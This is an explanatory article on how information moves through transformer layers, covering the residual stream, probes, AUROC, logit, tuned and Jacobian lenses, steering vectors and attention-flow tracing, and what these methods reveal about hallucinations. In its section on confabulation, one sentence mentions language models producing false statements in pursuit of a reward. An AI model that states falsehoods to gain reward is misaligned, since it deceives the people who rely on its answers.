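# Information flow through transformer layers and what it explains about errors in generated text

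## What does it mean for information to move through a transformer?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one word at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every word that could come next. A program picks one of those words, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 with a stack of near-identical layers. Each word of the input enters at the bottom of the stack as a list of numbers, every layer changes the numbers, and the probabilities come out at the top.

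Researchers can inspect every number a transformer computes between its input and its output. In the study of information flow, they use these numbers to investigate at which layer a piece of content first appears, how it gets from the question to the answer, and whether it is lost on the way. Much of the appeal of this work is that it might help explain errors. Language models state false things fluently, and if a fault at some identifiable point in the model produced those statements, engineers would know where to look for a warning and perhaps where to make a repair. But detecting an error, locating its cause and explaining it are different tasks. For example, a score computed from a middle layer can reliably flag wrong answers without showing what caused them.

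### One prompt, from bottom to top

Before a transformer processes the prompt "The capital of France is", a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of "thanks for all the", which might become 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Common short words are usually one token each, so "word" can stand for "token" here. Each number selects one row of a large table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, 512 numbers long in the original transformer and usually thousands long today. The model also needs information about word order. The simplest method adds another vector that depends on the word's position, while other models build relative position into the attention step described below.

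The model now has five vectors, and none contains information about the other four words. The vector for "is" would be the same in "The price of eggs is".

The layers change that. Jurafsky and Martin put their number at 12 to 96 or more. The vector at one position after layer l is that position's hidden state, h(l). Every layer has two parts, an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small network that works on one position at a time. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, write the update as

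h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the output of attention and m(l) the output of the MLP. The MLP computes m(l) from h(l−1) + a(l), so it works on whatever attention has just brought in. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe this serial order as the one most current models use; in some others, such as Google's PaLM, the MLP takes only h(l−1). The formula also leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each part.

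The plus signs matter more than anything else in the formula. A layer does not replace the hidden state; it adds to it. Written out for a stack of L layers, the last hidden state is

h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L)

and this running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, point out that the sum lets researchers split a final vector into the contributions of single components. It also means that content from an early layer stays in the stream unless a later component adds something that cancels it. Cancelling does happen. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites convincing evidence of it from a small model, in which several attention heads remove what a head in the first layer had written. So when a piece of content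 vanishes partway up the stack, that is not in itself a fault.

### What attention does and what the MLP does

Attention moves content between positions. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "is", the head takes the dot product of the query at "is" with the key at each position up to and including "is", and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the key. A softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.6 on "France", 0.3 on "capital" and 0.1 on the rest. The head adds up the value vectors in those proportions, and one more matrix converts the sum into a vector that is added to the residual stream at "is".

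A mask sets the attention weights on all later words to zero, so the position of "France" can use information from "capital", but not the reverse.

In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions, since normalisation and the MLPs treat each position separately. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracing data through applications built on language models, bases its theory on this fact but notes an exception for hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers that also carry content across positions. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes information as flowing along two axes, up the residual stream at a single position and across from earlier positions through attention. In the France prompt, the model computes its prediction only from the hidden state at "is", so the name of the country can affect the answer only if attention carries something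 about it to that position, at some layer, directly or through a position in between.

The MLP applies the same function at every position. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a wider one (2,048 numbers against 512 in the original transformer), applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the old width. The MLP matters here because "Paris" occurs nowhere in the prompt, so the link between France and Paris has to come from weights the model learned in training. According to Barez and colleagues, MLPs often retrieve such facts, while attention mainly routes and combines information. This division is only a tendency, since a head's value and output matrices are learned weights too, and nothing in the architecture prevents a head from transforming the content it carries.

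After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix that turns the hidden state at "is" into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the whole journey at one position: the residual stream begins as little more than the identity of the current word and ends as a vector from which the next word can be read directly. If no layer added anything, the embedding of "is" would go straight to the unembedding, and the *Primer* notes that this direct path mainly captures which word tends to follow which. Everything in the prediction that is particular to France comes from what the layers add. (Methods called lenses use the unembedding to turn hidden states from middle layers into words as well.)

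The last step is to choose the next word. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Either way, the chosen word is added to the input. If sampling picks "Lyon", the next pass starts from "The capital of France is Lyon".

### Bits, probes and AUROC

Two quantities from information theory describe such a set of probabilities. The surprisal of a word with probability p is −log₂ p, in bits, so a word with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit and a word with probability 1/8 carries 3. Entropy is the average surprisal, with each word weighted by its own probability. Two imaginary models might complete the prompt like this:

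- Paris 1/2, Lyon 1/4, Nice 1/4: the surprisal of "Paris" is 1 bit and the entropy is 1.5 bits.
- Paris 1/8, Lyon 7/8: the surprisal of "Paris" is 3 bits and the entropy is about 0.54 bits.

The model that gives Lyon the highest probability has lower entropy than the other model, even though its answer is worse. This is possible because entropy measures only how spread out the probabilities are, and a model can concentrate them on a false answer. Mutual information, which is also defined using entropy, is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another.

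Hidden states do not come with probabilities, so researchers often study them with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the hidden states of one layer. For example, researchers could collect the hidden states at "is" from thousands of prompts about different countries, label each with the country's continent, and train a linear classifier on them. They would then test it on countries that were not in the training data. If it predicts their continents accurately, the continent is decodable at that layer. Barez and colleagues list several ways in which probes can mislead. A probe may detect something that only correlates with the property, such as a word's frequency when the property is its part of speech. A probe with enough capacity may also fit noise. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task in 2019 to check for this. Researchers train the same kind of probe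 on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A large difference suggests that the property comes from the hidden states rather than from the probe.

When the property is "this answer is wrong", the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one. If a detector gives two wrong answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers 0.6 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only ranking, so it does not show how many alarms would be false at a particular threshold, which also depends on how common errors are.

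### Present is not the same as used

"Information flow" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the statistical sense, a layer holds information about something if one could predict that thing from the layer's hidden states. Researchers test for this with probes. In the causal sense, information flows along a route if changing what the route carries changes the output. Researchers test for this by deleting part of a hidden state or by patching it, which means replacing it with the corresponding part from another run.

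In the France prompt, a probe could very likely recover the country's name from the hidden state at "France" after the last layer, but that hidden state can no longer affect the next word. No layer remains to carry information from it to "is", and the unembedding computes the next word from the hidden state at "is" alone. Replacing the vector at "France" with zeros at that point would leave the probability of "Paris" unchanged.

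*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports what appears to be the same thing in transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes decoded the count accurately from the objects' positions, yet patching those positions no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the object positions flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count from them. Probes can therefore miss a route that affects the prediction, as well as detect one that doesn't. Patching can show that a position influences the output, but not whether that position carries the answer or only an intermediate signal.

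Even so, some of the information a probe finds can affect the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a hidden state into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. It ranked the features by how closely they matched a probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output substantially more often than deleting the same number that ranked high only on the probe list, or the same number chosen at random. The model used only part of what the probe had picked up, and the probe's weights alone could not show which part. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) mentions a parallel in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category across much of the visual system, but only some of those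 signals predict how people categorise it.

A model can give a wrong answer even when its hidden state contains information about the right one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tested models on prompts that assign a value to a name, continue with filler and a competing assignment, and then request the original value. On trials where Qwen2.5-3B had picked a wrong value, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right one 74 per cent of the time, against about 2 per cent by chance. The paper calls this information "present but not used". It defines the available information as the mutual information between the right value and the hidden state, and the used information as the mutual information between the right value and the model's choice. A gap between these two statistical quantities proves that the hidden state contains more information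 about the right value than the choice reflects, but it does not identify the component that failed to pass the value on.

Showing that a model does *not* use a piece of information is hard. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers remove the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction where a probe detects a property, then measure the effect on the model's performance. If performance drops, the property probably mattered, provided that the removal took out nothing else. If performance holds up, a redundant copy or another pathway may have supplied the same information, as Barez and colleagues warn. In most of the stack, the architecture doesn't settle whether the model uses a piece of information, but it does for the vector at "France", which makes that example unusually clear.

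### Errors, hallucinations and confabulations

A hallucination is fluent output that is false or that the given text does not support. An answer can have one of these faults without the other. "The capital of France is Lyon" is a factual error because it is false in the real world. But if the prompt includes a short story in which France has moved its government to Lyon, and a user asks for the capital in the story, "Paris" would be a contextual error because it contradicts the story, even though it is true in the real world. An answer that adds something the text neither supports nor rules out is also a contextual error. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between "factuality" and "faithfulness" hallucinations.

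An older pair of terms, *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucination, divides errors differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine when the article reported its approval. An extrinsic hallucination is one that the input can neither support nor refute, such as a claim about the extinction of an invented "Parisian Tiger". *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) instead defines extrinsic hallucination as output not grounded in the training data, and objects that the split between faithfulness and factuality confuses the source of an error with the standard for judging it. The objection is a good one, because a false statement about the world may come from failing to retrieve a fact or from misreading a correct passage in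 the prompt. "Factual error" and "contextual error" therefore refer here only to the standard that an answer fails, and experiments are needed to find the cause.

The two kinds of error suggest different places to look for the cause. In a contextual error, the prompt contained the right content, so attention had to bring it to the position of the answer. In a factual error with no helpful text in the prompt, the weights had to supply the right content. Mixing the two kinds can make comparisons between methods unreliable. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that results on hallucination benchmarks differ partly because the benchmarks define hallucination differently.

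"Confabulation" is a narrower term, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and at other times G12D, under identical instructions. The researchers group sampled answers by meaning before computing the entropy, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Their definition deliberately excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, systematic failures of reasoning, and false statements that a model produces in pursuit of a reward.

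Later authors sometimes include a cause in the definition of confabulation. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes it as a model answering without sufficient knowledge, which leads to arbitrary or inconsistent answers. Resampling cannot establish that cause. In the sotorasib case, the model gave the right answer on some runs, so something in its weights favoured that answer at least part of the time. The variation alone cannot show whether the model stored the fact weakly or stored it well and retrieved it unreliably.

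## How can a middle layer be read as words, and what do the readings show?

A hidden state from a middle layer has the same length as the final one, so researchers can multiply it by the unembedding too and see which words score highest. For the prompt "The capital of France is", they could do this at "is" after every layer and note where "Paris" first scores highest. Unlike a probe, this kind of lens needs no labelled examples, and researchers don't have to decide in advance which property to look for.

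Training only optimizes a model's final output, so the hidden state after layer 10 need not make sense when multiplied by a matrix that the model normally applies after layer 32. The three main lenses deal with this problem differently and can give quite different readings of the same layer.

### Three lenses

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 (a logit is a word's score before the softmax). It applies the model's final steps to the hidden state from layer l without any correction:

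logit lens = softmax(W · norm(h(l)))

Here W is the unembedding and norm is the normalisation just before it. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the reading is the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing. It takes one matrix multiplication and no training. The lens assumes that a direction in the hidden state means the same thing at layer l as it does at the top, which is reasonable for the last layers but increasingly doubtful in earlier ones. Other methods make the same assumption, including layer-wise usable information (LI), which measures each layer through the logit lens, and some decoding methods that contrast the readings of different layers to make answers more factual.

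Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for differences between layers. It first passes the hidden state through a learned map:

tuned lens = softmax(W · norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l)))

A(l) is a square matrix and b(l) is a vector, and each layer has its own pair. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, give the training objective. Over a large amount of text, the training procedure chooses A(l) and b(l) to minimise the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final probabilities p and the lens's probabilities q:

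KL(p, q) = Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w) / q(w)]

The sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are the same. If the model's final probabilities are Paris 1/2, Lyon 1/4 and Nice 1/4, and the lens gives Paris 1/4, Lyon 1/2 and Nice 1/4, the divergence is 0.5 − 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 bits.

For a model with hidden states 4,096 numbers long, A(l) has about 17 million entries per layer. Researchers fit them once for each model, and after that each reading takes little compute. The lens's weakness is that it is trained to predict the final output by any means, including correlation. If a hidden state stands for "Mars", and prompts that lead to it usually end in "red", the best-fitting map will turn that state into "red" even if the model has not computed the colour yet.

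*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, replaces the trained map with measured effects. Its Jacobian lens starts from a small nudge. Suppose a researcher adds a tiny amount to one number in the hidden state at position t and layer l. Once the remaining layers have run, the final hidden states at t and at every later position t′ will have shifted a little. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. For example, if adding 0.01 to the third number raises the seventh number of the final state by 0.02, the entry in row 7 and column 3 is 2. The lens uses an average of many such tables:

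J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens = softmax(W · norm(J(l) h(l)))

A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both a direction's general tendency to make the model produce some word and the direction's particular effect in that prompt. Averaging over prompts keeps mostly the general tendency. The top words are therefore those that the hidden state would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, across many contexts.

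The researchers averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Each sequence needs one backward pass, the calculation that yields derivatives, for every number in the final hidden state. For a model 4,096 numbers wide, that would be about four million passes, although computers can run many at once. In the paper's tests, ten sequences were already enough to beat the other two lenses. Once J(l) has been computed, a reading takes one extra matrix multiplication. But the lens greatly simplifies the model by treating all the remaining layers as a single linear map that is the same for every prompt.

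The lenses' readings differ most when a question has an unstated intermediate step. On one such question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". Going up the layers, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in lower layers. The tuned lens already ranked "red" first 38 per cent of the way up, with "Mars" only at lower ranks.

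Anthropic's researchers repeated the comparison on six sets of prompts for which they knew the intermediate word. The Jacobian lens was best at finding that word on every set, and the tuned lens did worse than the other two. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next word, and the Jacobian lens was worst. So the tuned lens is more useful for learning when the output becomes predictable, and the Jacobian lens for learning what the model is computing before then.

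Single tokens are a poor format for some content. The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so on a prompt about blackmail it gives only "black". Its output is also a flat list, so if the top words are "spider", "legs" and "eight", it doesn't show how the model relates them. The researchers tried a variant for longer words, which averages the hidden states from passages that end just before the word would appear. This variant found intermediate words about equally well at lengths from one to four tokens, whereas the Jacobian lens got much worse as the words got longer. However, it needs a few hundred runs of the model per word and, like the tuned lens, sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

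### Frequent words in the early layers

Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to four open models: GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top word at each layer. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top words were among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Almost 80 per cent of these early top words had changed by the last layer. They call this "Guess-then-Refine". In their account, the early layers have gathered too little context to improve on a guess based on word frequency, and later layers replace that guess with a word that fits the passage.

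The logit lens does not show this pattern. At the same depths, most of its top words come from outside the thousand most common. The researchers attribute this to the logit lens itself, which is known to work badly in early layers. They are probably right, since almost all of the vocabulary is rare words and a meaningless reading would usually produce one. But then the tuned lens is the only evidence for the early guesses, and it could produce them by itself. Its vector b(l) is the same for every input, so even if a hidden state contained nothing useful about the next word, the lens could reduce its KL divergence by outputting the same probabilities every time. The best fixed probabilities are the average of the model's final ones, in which frequent words rank highest.

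The paper checks this in two ways. In the first, the researchers compared each word's average probability under the tuned lens in early layers with its average probability in the model's final output. The two matched closely, so they conclude that the lens does not inflate frequent words. However, a lens that had learned only to output the model's average probabilities would also pass this check.

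In the second, better check, the researchers retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the training objective cut by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a word outside the top hundred. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top word in early layers. This is evidence against the idea that KL training makes the lens favour frequent words over rarer ones, although it covers only one word. The researchers also argue that such a bias would not fade with depth, because every layer's map has the same objective. But the lens needs to fall back on frequent words only where the hidden state is uninformative, so the bias would fade with depth too.

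*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a more direct test, on a Claude model. In roughly the first third of the layers, the matrix A(l) had almost no effect. When the researchers removed b(l), the tuned lens gave nearly the same readings as the logit lens, so its advantage at these depths came from b(l), which does not depend on the input. This may not fully apply to Pythia, where the top word in early layers was not always the same, so the readings must have depended partly on the input, most likely on the current word. The evidence suggests that early hidden states contain little that predicts the next word and that the tuned lens fills the gap with word frequencies, so it does not justify calling these readings the model's guesses.

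This affects another of the paper's findings. When the model's final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top of the tuned-lens ranking around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. The researchers take this as a sign that easy words need less computation. But a lens that favours frequent words in early layers will match the final prediction early whenever that prediction is a frequent word, even if the model has not yet settled on it.

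The results on facts don't have this problem, because few answers are among the most frequent words. For correct answers three tokens long, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. That makes sense, since "City" is easy to predict after "New York". The first token of a longer answer also took more layers to become the top prediction than a one-token answer did. This last difference disappeared when the models recalled a wrong fact. The researchers suggest that recalling a wrong fact may take less effort, but they haven't tested this, and they had to use another language model to decide where each wrong answer ended.

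### What the middle layers contain

Gupta and colleagues' best evidence for separate stages comes from an experiment that does not need a lens. On multiple-choice exam questions, the tuned lens had shown the valid letters, A to D, rising to the top ranks in the first half of the model, and the choice between them coming later. To test this, the researchers took the hidden state at the answer position from a different task, labelling a review "positive" or "negative", and patched it into the same layer of the exam run. The model still answered with a letter when the patch was in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was in the later layers. The depth of this switch matched the tuned lens's estimate in three of the four models. The exception was Llama3-8B, apparently because "neutral", which was not a valid label, also ranked high.

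The Jacobian lens gives more detailed readings. The Anthropic paper numbers the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 100, as percentages of depth. Up to about layer 38, the readings are mostly noise. From about 38 to 92, they show concepts that often appear neither in the prompt nor in the next word. In the last few layers, the top words are candidates for the next token. In one experiment, researchers told the model to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through "crookedly", the readings went from "arithmetic" and "math" in lower layers to "nine", then "seven", and finally "edly", the rest of the word being copied.

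Several statistics change at about the same depths. For example, the top word tends to stay the same from one position to the next in the middle band, but not in the early or final layers. These statistics all use the lens and could share its faults, so the researchers also ran a test without it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced a country's embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings in varying proportions. In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly between the two countries as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country until the blend reached a threshold, then jumped to the other. Something does seem to change in the model at that depth. It remains unclear whether the earlier layers have no content that could be put into words, or whether they have such content but are too far from the output for the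 lens to read it.

Interventions show that the model uses at least some of what the lens finds. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, it answered "Soccer". They then swapped the hidden state's components along the lens's directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". Across many such trials, the swap put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs 88 per cent of the time. In another experiment, they deleted the ten strongest lens directions at each position over a wide range of layers. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification hardly changed.

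That second result also shows that the lens leaves a lot out, since the model could do a good deal without these directions, which never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the hidden states. In another experiment, the model had to predict the next word of a passage where the grammar called for the past tense. It got the tense right, but "past" never appeared in the readings. When the researchers instead asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. A model can therefore use a property that the lens doesn't display. For research on errors, this means that a right answer missing from the middle-layer readings may still be in the hidden state.

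### What the later layers still do

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied depth mainly by removing parts of the model. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems. They skipped one layer at a time, passing its input straight to the next layer, and measured how much the output of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers' outputs much more than skipping one in the second half did, but the effect on the final prediction was about the same. They conclude that the later layers do important work but mostly don't build on one another.

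They then skipped a layer only at positions up to some point in the text and measured the effect on the words after that point. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model now made almost no difference, except for a few layers at the very top. So most of what an earlier word contributes to later ones has left its position by the middle of the stack. Similarly, when researchers replaced the hidden state of one word in a sum with an uninformative average in Llama 3.1 8B, the answer was affected only if they did so in the first half of the layers.

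What are the later layers doing, then? Two other measurements suggest that they adjust the probabilities of the next word. Under the logit lens, the KL divergence from the final output starts to fall around the middle, and the top five words start to agree with the model's final five. The direction of what the layers add changes there too. Much of the first half adds vectors that point partly against the existing residual stream, which suggests that those layers are erasing content, while the second half adds vectors that point along it. (The paper cautions that this measure can miss new content when a layer erases and writes at the same time.)

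With the Jacobian lens, the output stretch begins at about 92 per cent of the depth. This figure and the change at 50 per cent come from different models and measure different things. A layer 70 per cent of the way up can still be working on a concept at its own position when its output no longer matters to later positions. In the Anthropic paper, the attention heads that best copy lens-readable content to later positions lie mostly in the first half of the middle band, which fits well with what Csordás and colleagues found.

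A more serious disagreement concerns problems with several steps. Csordás and colleagues computed a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by how much each layer influences later words. If a model solved one step and passed the result to deeper layers for the next, harder problems should have higher scores. But scores did not rise for questions with more steps or for harder maths problems, with 20 examples tested at each level. In contrast, the readings from Claude show "nine" before "seven" and "Mars" before "red", and swapping an intermediate concept often changed the answer to match.

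The swaps are stronger evidence about the prompts they cover, because they test how changing one step affects the next. A flat depth score is also compatible with step-by-step work, since a model might fit two steps into the band of layers it uses for one. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a newer model than Llama 3.1 and may be better at this.

### Steering with vectors that a lens cannot read

Steering means adding a vector to a hidden state to change what the model does. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used steering to test what lenses can find. For a task such as naming a country's capital, Nadaf ran 15 prompts that included correct examples and 15 that did not, then averaged the hidden states at the last position within each group. The difference between the two averages is a "function vector". Nadaf added multiples of this vector to the hidden states of prompts without examples and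 checked whether the model now did the task.

The study tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving 72 combinations. Nadaf expected steering to fail wherever the logit lens could not find the answer. Both worked in 58 combinations. In 10, steering worked but the lens had the right token among its top ten less than 10 per cent of the time, even at its best layer. In only three did the lens work and steering fail. The most striking case was the capitals task in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where adding the function vector at layer 4 gave an accuracy of 0.880, while the logit lens and a version of the tuned lens both peaked at 0.056.

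That comparison is less fair than it looks. Elsewhere, the paper reports a steering accuracy of 0.665 for the same task and model. Its tuned lens is also weaker than the one Belrose and colleagues introduced. It can only rescale and shift each number in the hidden state separately, and Nadaf trained it to reproduce the last hidden state instead of the final probabilities.

The scoring matters more, because steering counts as a success if the capital appears anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens succeeds only if the right token is among the ten most likely for the next position. The lens's peak of 0.056 comes from layer 32, the last one, where the logit lens gives the model's own output. So without steering, the model was rarely about to give the capital as its next word. Nadaf also applied the logit lens to the steered runs, where it reached at most 0.078. If that figure includes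 the last layer, the steered model must usually have produced the capital later than the position the lens was reading, or in a form that the lens test didn't count. Much of the gap between 0.880 and 0.056 may come from this difference in scoring.

Scoring does not explain all of the gaps, however. Nadaf trained a two-layer neural network as a probe on hidden states from unsteered prompts and tested it on countries it had not seen. The right answer was among its top ten in 39.6% of cases, well above a control trained on shuffled labels. The hidden states therefore contained some information about the capital that neither lens could read. The probe closed five of the ten gaps in this way. The control was essential, because on a task about the colours of objects both the probe and the control scored above 80% in every model. There are so few common colours that a list of ten will usually include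 the right one.

A simpler result in the same paper avoids the scoring problem. Nadaf applied the unembedding to the function vectors. Even for tasks where steering was more than 90 per cent accurate, such as forming plurals, the top words were fragments like "deo" and "aday", and on average at most 3.5 per cent of the top 50 were correct outputs for the task. A vector that makes a model form plurals need not resemble any particular plural. So if a model made an error because it had picked up the wrong instruction, a lens might show nothing unusual until the wrong answer appeared.

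### Which directions the Jacobian lens favours

An average of many Jacobians need not look like any one of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out what survives the averaging. Take a direction v in the hidden state, with length 1. The matrix J(l) turns it into a vector whose length measures how strongly the lens responds to v, and that length is a product of three factors:

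‖J(l) v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a(v), is the average size of the change in the final hidden states after a small nudge along v. It is large if the effect of the nudge grows from layer to layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. Lag coherence, ρ_τ, is high if the nudge has much the same effect on all the later positions, and context coherence, ρ_c, is high if it has much the same effect in different texts.

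Suppose a nudge changes some output by +3 in half of all texts and by −1 in the other half. The average size of the change is 2, but the average change is +1, so the context coherence is 1/2. If the changes were +2 and −2, the coherence would be 0, and the lens would miss the direction completely even though the nudge had a strong effect in every text.

The formula follows from the definitions of the three factors, so it holds for any model. Ostrow and colleagues also measured the factors in four open models, using text that was not used to compute the lens. In every model, the directions the lens responds to most strongly were more coherent than random ones.

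This helps to explain two of Anthropic's findings. The first is that the lens's directions account for so little of the variation in the hidden states. None of the three factors depends on how much the hidden states vary along v, so the lens can pick out a direction along which they hardly vary. The second is that the middle-layer readings are abstract and persist from word to word. A document's topic steadily affects the words that follow, while a word's grammatical type matters only briefly. The lens gives more weight to steady effects, so it favours topics, and the persistence is partly a product of the method. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of related lenses for picking out effects that alternate from one position to the next.

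Context coherence is the most important of the three factors for studying errors. A model might misread a passage because of an effect that occurs only in passages of that kind, and averaging over a thousand unrelated texts would tend to hide that effect. Researchers have to intervene on the failing prompt to find such a fault.

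## How is the route from question to answer traced?

A lens reads one position at one layer, so it can't show where the content came from or where it went. Tracing a route means connecting positions and layers. Information flow here means a causal route. The tracing methods that need the least computation only estimate such routes from numbers the model has already computed. Those that need more change something inside the model and measure the effect on its output.

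### Attention weights and attention flow

Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's output, as Barez and colleagues recount in their history of the field. If the last position puts a weight of 0.6 on "France", that does not necessarily mean 60 per cent of the content came from there.

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tested whether attention weights show which input words matter to a prediction. They trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key". They replaced each input word in turn with an "unknown" token, measured how much the probability of the correct verb form changed, and compared these changes with the attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer,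 −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

Attention weights don't trace the route in higher layers because information from different positions has already mixed. The hidden state at "key" contains information about the other words, and their hidden states contain information about "key", so the attention weight on a position no longer shows how much attention goes to the word that entered there.

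Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways of following the weights back to the input. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer to get a table of attention weights W. Then they mix in the identity matrix I, since the residual stream also carries each position's own content upwards:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

*Attention rollout* multiplies the weights along every path from the top to an input word and adds up the results. *Attention flow* treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow between the top and the input word. Suppose the top position gives a weight of 0.5 to a middle position, which gives 0.2 to "key". This path contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 in rollout, but up to 0.2 in attention flow, the capacity of its narrowest pipe. If two paths share a pipe, they also share its capacity.

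In the last layer, the correlations rose to 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for attention flow, though they varied a lot between sentences. The improvement did not carry over well to a larger model that classifies the sentiment of reviews. For that model, Abnar and Zuidema compared the weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input word, and neither method's correlation exceeded 0.14.

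Both methods also ignore the content that the heads move. A head can put a weight of 0.9 on a position and still add almost nothing to the residual stream if the value vector there is small. Both methods leave out the MLPs and assume an equal split between attention and the residual stream. Language models add another problem, because the mask lets every later position attend to the first words but lets very few attend to the last ones. Abnar and Zuidema used a small model without a mask, and they warn that a mask would bias both methods towards the beginning of the text.

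### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, work with the vectors that the components add instead of the attention weights alone. Each hidden state is a sum, so their algorithm starts at the final hidden state, finds which of the added vectors account for most of it, moves down to the places those vectors came from, and repeats. It splits the output of an attention head into one vector per input position, which takes care of the small value vectors. For a hidden state y and one of the vectors z that add up to it, the importance of z is its share of the total proximity:

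proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

Here ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in y. For example, the vectors (4, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0) add up to (4, 2). Their proximities are 5, 2 and 0, so their importances are 0.71, 0.29 and 0. The algorithm keeps only the connections whose importance is above a threshold, such as 0.04, and these form the set of routes for that prediction.

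This method takes one run of the model. For a batch of 50 prompts, Ferrando and Voita needed 5 seconds, compared with a reported 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching. Their method also works on any text, whereas patching needs a second, contrasting prompt.

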